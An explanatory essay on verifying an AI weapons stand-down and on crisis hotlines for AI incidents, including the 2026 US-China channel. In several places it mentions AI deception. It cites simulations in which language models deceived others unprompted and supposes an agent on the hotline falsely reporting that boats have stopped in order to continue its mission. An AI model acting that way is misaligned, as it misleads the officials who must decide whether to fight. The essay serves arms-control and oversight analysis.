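Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, an armistice suspends military operations. A serious violation by one side entitles the other to denounce the armistice or even, in urgent cases, to resume fighting immediately. If private individuals break it on their own initiative, the injured side may only demand their punishment and compensation. The regulations don't cover a machine that attacks contrary to its government's orders. A government that lost a ship to such an attack would probably treat it as a serious violation by the other side, so that it could fire back.

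### Confirming that the boats are inactive

Suppose two states have agreed to a ceasefire and each has declared 100 unmanned attack boats. An inspector would need to confirm that the boats are inactive, that they carry the software their owner declared, and that no copy of this software is directing weapons elsewhere. Existing methods work fairly well for the boats themselves.

The simplest method is to collect the boats in agreed places and watch them. Nepal did this with ordinary weapons at the end of its civil war. Under a 2006 agreement, Maoist fighters moved into camps and locked their weapons in containers, and the army locked up a matching number of its own. Each side kept its own keys, but UN monitors watched the containers and fitted them with alarms. Either side could have taken its weapons back, but would have had trouble doing so secretly.

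Satellites can watch large areas. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States cut up old bombers and left the pieces in the open, where Russian satellites could see them. A photograph of 100 boats at a pier is good evidence of where they were at that moment, but if the next satellite passes four hours later, a boat that travels at 30 knots could be 120 nautical miles away.

Inspectors on the ground can learn more. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but the two carried different warheads, so inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads emitted.

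The checks on a boat would be cruder. Inspectors could check the tank for fuel and the launcher for ammunition, and confirm that the firing circuit was open. They could then close the hatches with tamper-evident seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used such seals, along with cameras, to monitor nuclear material.

These verification methods all exist, but no treaty applies them to autonomous weapons, and they work only while governments admit inspectors. Inspections under New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

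### How many boats to check

With limited time, inspectors might check only a random sample. If 5 of the 100 boats are still active and the inspectors check 20, the chance that all five are among the 80 unchecked boats is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32.

They would therefore miss every active boat about 32% of the time. Other cases work the same way:

| Boats still active | Chance of missing them all, 20 checked | 45 checked | 80 checked |
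|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 55% | 20% |
| 5 | 32% | 4.6% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |

A single stray boat among 100 is the hardest to find. Inspectors would have to check 95 boats to have a 95% chance of finding it, so they might as well check them all.

These figures hold only if inspectors always recognise an active boat. If they recognise one only 80% of the time, the chance of finding none of the five in a sample of 20 rises from 32% to 41%. Repeated visits reduce the chance of missing them all. Three separate samples of 20 would miss all five boats only about 3% of the time if inspectors recognised every active boat they checked, the boats stayed active, and nobody moved them to avoid inspection.

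Arms-control treaties can work with modest odds of detection, because a 68% chance of getting caught will deter many governments that are thinking of cheating. A software fault can't be deterred, so sampling is less useful when a few boats are still active and their owner honestly believes they have stopped. It works very well when the whole fleet shares a fault, since the first boat checked would probably reveal it. An honest owner also has good reason to check all 100 boats itself and share the results, which a cheating government would not do.

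The calculation assumes that the declared total of 100 boats is correct. If the navy has hidden ten more in a shed, sampling the declared boats won't reveal them. But boats are large, and inspectors can search sheds, watch harbours and compare the declared total with the number the shipyards have built.

### Confirming which software is on board

Physically inspecting a boat doesn't reveal what program is on its computer. The usual way to compare programs is with a cryptographic hash, a short string of digits calculated from an entire file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A state could hand over the hash of its software before a crisis without revealing any of the code. Inspectors could later hash the software they found on a boat and check whether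 the two hashes matched.

Inspectors can't rely on the boat's computer to report its own hash, because tampered software can return a stored copy of the correct one. Many ordinary laptops address this with a separate security chip, which records the software that loads at start-up and signs the record with a key that the software can't read. But a rival would have to trust that the navy that bought the chips hadn't kept copies of the keys or found another way to forge the signature.

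A match would also prove only that the boat carries the declared software, not that the software will stay stopped. Fujimoto and Benz think existing arms control is unprepared for this kind of problem. Checks on missiles rely on physical measurements that trained experts can compare with objective standards. According to Fujimoto and Benz, AI has no equivalent method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. Mechanistic interpretability researchers are trying to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do, but their methods don't yet give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept.

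This seems right about software, but inspectors can verify a stand-down with less information. An inspector who knows that a boat has no fuel doesn't need to predict what its neural network would do with a full tank.

Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly deal with very large systems in data centres. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit suggested that specialised chips could save occasional snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could later check the developer's account of that training. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They point out that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

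These proposals might eventually suit a planning agent that needs thousands of advanced chips. They would be little help in verifying attack boats, because each boat's software may fit on one small computer.

### Copies that nobody can count

Suppose inspectors find 20 copies of a planning agent on a navy's servers and confirm that all 20 are switched off. They have checked most of the copies if the navy had 25, but almost none if it had 25,000. An engineer can make another copy in minutes and keep it on a disk in a drawer, so there may be no shipyard records or harbour photographs to help estimate the total. Without a total, or a complete list to sample from, nobody can calculate an equivalent of the 32%.

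Inspectors could estimate how many copies of an AI agent exist the way biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake. Biologists might catch 50 fish, mark them, put them back and catch another 50. If 10 of the second catch are marked, the lake probably holds about 250 fish. The method assumes that unmarked fish are as easy to catch as marked ones. Deliberately hidden copies of an agent are much harder to find than those on the navy's official servers, so the estimate could be far too low.

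Even a good estimate of how many copies of a planning agent are still active would be less reassuring than the same estimate for boats, because someone could make a hundred more copies from a single surviving one the same day.

Controlling what a copy can reach may be more practical than searching for every copy. If the boats accept orders from only three transmitters, inspectors can watch those transmitters. This helps only with weapons that need orders, and it would not help with a copy already aboard an undeclared boat.

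### Records of orders and actions

Inspectors may be able to establish what known systems did even if they can't find every system. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed using cryptographic records to show that a human had controlled each attack. The state would keep the full record, since it might reveal the state's sensors and tactics, and a treaty organisation would hold only a hash of it. If an attack looked suspicious, the organisation could request the record and recalculate the hash to check whether anyone had altered the record.

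The same approach could document a stand-down. A boat's log might state that a recall order arrived at 12:00:00 and that the firing circuit opened at 12:00:03. Engineers can link the entries in such a log so that each new hash depends on the previous one:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ).

Here *r*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash computed after the previous entry, and *H* is the hash function. Changing or removing an old entry would also change every later hash. If the boat sent its latest hash to the treaty organisation every ten minutes, its owner could rewrite at most the last ten minutes of the log without being detected.

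Businesses routinely use linked logs of this kind, but using them to verify a military stand-down is still only a proposal. The hashes can't show that an entry was true when the boat recorded it, or that the boat recorded everything it did. If a boat stops reporting, the gap could mean jamming, a sinking or an attack. The records would therefore be more useful for explaining an attack afterwards than for confirming that none is coming. An explanation could still calm the rival if it arrived before the rival responded.

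### Secrets and quick reversals

States have good reasons to keep inspectors away from their weapons, particularly when a ceasefire might not last. An engineer who studied the boats' target-recognition software might learn how to disguise a frigate, or might find a way to forge a recall order after seeing how the boats check one. The neutron measurements helped with a similar problem by identifying the missile without requiring its owner to hand over the design. Inspectors can likewise check fuel and ammunition without reading the boats' code.

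A state can also undo a halt quickly. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming long-range nuclear missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could verify this, and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes. A halt that consists of a software command is just as easy to reverse, because a new message can switch 100 boats back on a second after they were switched off.

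A stand-down mainly gives the rival warning time. If the halted boats stay within missile range of the rival's ships, it may get no warning. Pulling them back to 300 nautical miles beyond that range gives it ten hours, the time the boats would need to return at 30 knots. Moving their ammunition to a depot adds eight hours for rearming and raises the total to 18, provided that monitors at the depot notice when loading begins.

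A government that disarms its boats will be slower to defend itself if the other side cheats, so neither government will want to disarm all its boats first. Both could disarm ten boats at a time, with inspectors checking each batch on both sides before the next one starts. The stand-down would then take longer, and the last boats would stay armed until the end.

Some systems must keep running after a ceasefire, including ships' missile defences and the radars that would detect a violation. From outside, a system set to fire only at incoming missiles looks the same as one set to attack when an opportunity arises, because both stay on without firing until then.

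The system's own reports don't prove that it has stood down. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which language models deceived others without being told to. Inspectors could fly a decoy past a ship to see whether its defences fire, but a system that could tell the decoy from a real target would pass the test and might still be dangerous.

### Why no one can halt both armies

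Inspections take hours or days, while a fight between machines could restart in seconds. Stock exchanges face a similar difference in speed and handle it with circuit breakers, which pause trading, but Scharre sees no good military equivalent. The New York Stock Exchange introduced breakers tied to major indices after the 1987 crash. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index at one point fell by more than 9% as automated traders passed contracts back and forth at falling prices, and regulators later added breakers for individual stocks.

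The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* points out that combat has no central body that could trigger a halt. An exchange, by contrast, can stop all trading even if some trader's software would gain from one more sale, because every trade passes through the exchange's computers. The exchange also sees every price itself, so nobody has to agree on the figures first.

Two armies at war have no common computer that their attacks must pass through, no shared measurements, and no regulator that both obey. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it can't switch off either side's weapons.

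The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article nevertheless proposes a military version. Treaties would require every AI weapon and decision-support system to contain a breaker tied to an "escalation metric", calculated from factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, the breakers would pause or scale back offensive action on all sides. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could follow events. The article concedes that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying under the threshold, and that defenders might suffer short-term defeats, but argues that this is better than letting a skirmish grow into a wider war.

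Each state would rely on software inside its rival's weapons, which inspectors would struggle to verify for the reasons above. The two sides might also calculate different values for the metric. If the threshold is 50 attacking craft, and one fleet's sensors count 60 while the other's count 45, the first fleet stops and the second keeps firing. A side that was losing could launch cheap decoys to trip the breaker, and a side that had just seized an island would welcome the pause. The metric would also be falling after a ceasefire, so a breaker designed to catch a rapid rise wouldn't react if one boat kept fighting.

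A company whose satellites carried both armies' orders would be more like an exchange, because it could cut off both sides. But the White House memorandum tells agencies to keep companies from having that power over American systems. Cutting the link also wouldn't stop a weapon built to work without one, and such weapons may become more common. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, as quoted by NDTV, says that the speed of future warfare and rivals' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

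## Hotlines for AI incidents

Nobody can switch off both armies' machines, so two governments that want a ceasefire to survive a stray attack have to talk to each other. A hotline is a direct line they set up and test in advance. Its value depends mostly on how the people at each end behave, so the best evidence is the record of earlier hotlines.

Suppose the navy whose boats sank the frigate has a hotline to its rival. It can say the boats are acting without orders and ask the rival to hold fire for six hours while crewed ships hunt them down. If the rival's jamming is blocking the recall, it can ask for ten minutes without jamming. Later it can report that it has recalled or sunk the last boat. The rival may have to call first, since a navy that has lost contact with its boats might not know they have attacked anyone.

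A hotline call may change how the rival's leader reacts to an attack, even though it doesn't stop the boats. In the earlier worked example, a calmer response sharply reduced the risk of disaster even though the machines attacked just as often.

### The line between Moscow and Washington

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. On 28 October 1962 Khrushchev had Radio Moscow broadcast his decision to remove the missiles, partly so that it would reach Washington sooner. The two governments agreed on a direct line the following June, and it opened on 30 August 1963. They chose teleprinters over telephones because a written message is harder to misunderstand and gives the reader time to think.

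The United States and the Soviet Union first used the line in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian one. The United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet commanders could have thought the aircraft were going to bomb Egypt. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were only going to investigate. A navy would need to send a similar message after a ceasefire to explain a movement that the other side could see but might misread. Johnson's message was fairly easy to believe because Soviet ships nearby could watch what the aircraft did next.

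In September 1971 the two countries went further and agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of nuclear war. The side that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. The agreement covers only nuclear weapons, but the same two duties would suit an attack boat that failed to respond to a recall order.

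### Calls that went unanswered

American and Chinese forces have had an agreement to consult on safety at sea since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008. Beijing has repeatedly cut off contact when relations worsened. It suspended the hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a *South China Morning Post* report. The list of countermeasures Beijing published at the time named talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and maritime safety meetings.

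In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, and his ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. The two governments agreed to restore the channel that November, but UA.News reports that they have made limited use of it.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University cites the balloon episode as a reason to doubt the existing military hotline, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. She says Chinese officials don't want to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". That could be too slow for the captain of a second frigate, who might have only minutes to respond.

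This record is discouraging, but it comes from disputes in which Beijing thought Washington was at fault and probably saw little to gain from talking. If Chinese boats had just sunk an American ship by mistake, Beijing would have a much stronger reason to use the hotline. An American president calling about an American malfunction could be less sure that Beijing would answer.

### The channel announced in 2026

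Shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for preventing AI accidents from becoming wars. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. The dialogue's work helps inform official talks.

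As The Straits Times reported, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so the two countries couldn't use the phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy.

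Jiang's other proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents, on which a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The option to say it is still investigating may be the most useful, because in the first ten minutes a navy often won't know why its boats attacked. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when the article appeared.

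CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported on 24 September that official talks on AI had begun during trade negotiations in New York, where He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, held a first dialogue. The next day the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a regular dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

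China's State Council published almost the same words on 26 September, with "AI" in place of "SI". The White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November, while the State Council said "in" November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

China's foreign ministry also announced that the two countries would speed up work on a memorandum about military crisis communication. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss it and other ways to exchange information quickly. UA.News calls this the working group's first meeting, but according to Global Times (2026), China's defence ministry counted it as the fourth. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

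According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the coming talks in Shenzhen to cover methods of testing AI models and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. The governments had agreed to build the channel but had not yet done so.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

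Bessent later told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. This would go beyond the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both governments keep to the agreement, a human who approves the launch of a boat may be unable to call it back.

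There is no public confirmation that the AI exchange due in November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said both sides had confirmed it for the 27th, with He and Bessent in charge. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He didn't appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the Shenzhen summit. They could still have met on the 27th.

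### What the governments had not settled by December

A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public documents didn't define a reportable incident or specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. By December, neither government appeared to have answered any of these questions publicly. At a forum in Hong Kong that month, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, was still urging the two sides to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report.

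Experts have suggested several types of incident that could trigger the use of a hotline. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

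These examples mostly involve company software on the internet. An attack boat belongs to a navy, which might instead use the military line to report an attack. That could work well if the officers on that line knew something about the boat's software. But trade negotiators have so far run the AI dialogue, and the published accounts of the November defence talks don't mention AI. In an emergency, the officials in each government who understand the software might work in a different office from those who know where the boats are.

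Staffing also matters because a warning is useful only if it reaches the person about to act on a mistake. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia weeks in advance. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Triolo thinks the AI channel would need dedicated technical staff, possibly from existing AI safety institutes.

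He also said that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, listed similar questions for the November talks, including how quickly each side should report, what information it should share and what should happen if it failed to report. A California state senator told the same outlet that his state could move ahead of the federal government. California already requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Even 24 hours would be far too slow to warn of an attack in progress.

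### An incidents agreement for autonomous weapons

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would create a forum for states to share information about military systems that use machine learning, and it could build on existing maritime talks between the United States and China.

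The original agreement dealt with American and Soviet crews who harassed each other at sea. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two governments agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other. Naval attachés would exchange information about collisions, and officers would meet every year to review what had gone wrong.

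Serious incidents became rarer after 1972, though the agreement may not have been the only cause, since relations between the two countries were also improving at the time. It couldn't prevent deliberate confrontations, such as in February 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. But the navies kept meeting in most years, even when their governments were barely talking to each other. It probably helped that the agreement didn't limit the size or weapons of either fleet, and that each side could see for itself whether the other was following the rules.

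An agreement on autonomous weapons could have similar rules about visible behaviour. For example, a recalled boat might have to surface, turn on its lights, slow to five knots and head for an agreed point. The rival could then see the withdrawal without inspecting the boat's code. States could also tell each other the time limits on their weapons.

A Soviet captain could read a signal and decide to turn away, but an uncrewed boat follows the rules only if its software detects that they apply. Once an admiral has found a fault, though, correcting the software on every boat is easier than changing the habits of a hundred captains. A goal-directed system is a harder problem, because it could follow all the rules on lights and distance until the moment it attacked.

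China might also object to the premise. In 2023 Li Shangfu, then its defence minister, said the way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from Chinese waters and airspace. Rules for safe encounters can look like permission for the encounters to continue. But China already discusses such rules with the United States. According to Global Times, the two navies met in Shanghai in November 2026 to review how they handle encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed on topics for 2027. Adding uncrewed vessels to those talks seems more achievable than negotiating a new treaty.

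A forum that meets once or twice a year can't end a fight that began ten minutes earlier, but it could give the people who answer the hotline standard messages and practice in using them. They might also know each other by name.

### When to believe "it was not us"

If AI agents accessed sensitive infrastructure in the US or China, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche made this point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A hotline would let a government give that assurance but would give its rival no reason to believe it, because a government that had ordered the attack would also want to call it a malfunction.

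Suppose that after the frigate sinks, its government thinks malfunction and deliberate attack are equally likely. The owner of the boats then calls on the hotline to say they malfunctioned. Every owner whose boats had malfunctioned would say this, and perhaps 90% of deliberate attackers would too, so the call should raise the government's estimate of the chance of a malfunction only from 50% to 53% (0.5 ÷ 0.95).

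The frigate's government then asks for the position of every boat still at sea and permission to sink them. An honest owner loses little by agreeing, since it wants the boats stopped anyway, but an attacker would lose the fleet it was planning to use. If 80% of honest owners agree and only 5% of attackers do, the answer is far more informative than the original claim:

| What the owner says | Honest owners who say it | Attackers who say it | Chance that it was a malfunction |
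|---|---|---|---|
| "It was a malfunction" | 100% | 90% | 53% |
| The same, and "here are the boats, sink them" | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| The same, but it refuses to give up the boats | 20% | 85% | 19% |

Whether this prevents retaliation depends on how bad each mistake would be. If failing to respond to a deliberate attack is twice as bad as retaliating for an accident, the frigate's government should hold back only when the chance of a malfunction is above two-thirds. The claim alone leaves the chance below that threshold, but the offer of the boats raises it above.

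The offer is convincing only if making it would hurt a liar more than an honest owner. An attacker that wanted to sink only that one frigate could willingly hand over the remaining boats, so the offer would prove much less. In that case, a claim that the rival can check is better. The owner might produce a log, sealed before the attack, that shows a recall order at noon. Even this wouldn't be conclusive, because an attacker could have sent a recall that it knew the boats would ignore.

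In a similar incident in March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan, its nuclear-armed rival. India took two days to publicly admit firing the missile, and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan asked why India hadn't told it immediately and proposed a joint investigation, which India didn't accept. That August, India dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures, so human error was at least partly to blame. Pakistan didn't retaliate, but the missile had killed nobody and the two countries weren't in a crisis, so two days of silence after the loss of a frigate would be much more dangerous.

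### Lies, embarrassment and late replies

If a claim of malfunction always earned restraint, a government could keep sinking ships and apologising each time. Repeated claims would become less credible, though. If earlier "malfunctions" had led the frigate's government to put the initial probability of a malfunction at 10% instead of 50%, the offer of the boats would raise it to only 64%, just under the two-thirds needed for restraint. But a single false claim may still earn restraint.

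Requiring a government to pay compensation when it reports a malfunction would make false reports less attractive, but it would also give the government another reason to stay silent about real malfunctions. States could avoid this by agreeing that the owner of a weapon pays for any damage it does after a ceasefire, whether or not the attack was deliberate, so that admitting a malfunction costs nothing extra.

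Governments have other reasons to keep quiet. An admission humiliates the leader and reveals a fault in the fleet that the enemy might exploit. After its armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner by mistake in January 2020, Iran denied it for three days before admitting it. The AI players in Payne's war games never told their rivals about an accident. Admitting an accident over a private line is less humiliating than admitting it publicly. The line also needs protection from leaks, and Triolo expects that how long the US-China channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

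A more basic limitation is that hotlines are slow. Jiang warns that automated cyber operations could escalate before people can intervene, for example when one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. A telephone call can't interrupt an exchange that lasts four seconds, but people may still have to decide afterwards whether to send more ships or fire missiles at a port, and a call can reach them before they do. In Freeman's account, the slowest part would be the wait for political approval. Leaders could shorten it by authorising duty officers in advance to send one message, such as "unexplained attack by our boats, under investigation, no order given". The officers would need access to the order logs to know that no order had been given.

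An enemy, or a third country that wanted the war to continue, might also forge a message. Encryption makes this difficult, and the operators of the Moscow-Washington line exchanged test messages every hour to confirm that it worked. Neither precaution would stop an insider, or an AI agent with access to the line that was trying to keep its own mission going. The agent could falsely report that all the boats had stopped. Governments can reduce this danger by keeping AI agents off the line and by checking each message against other evidence. If word comes over the hotline that the boats have turned back, the frigate's captain should look at the radar before standing down his guns.
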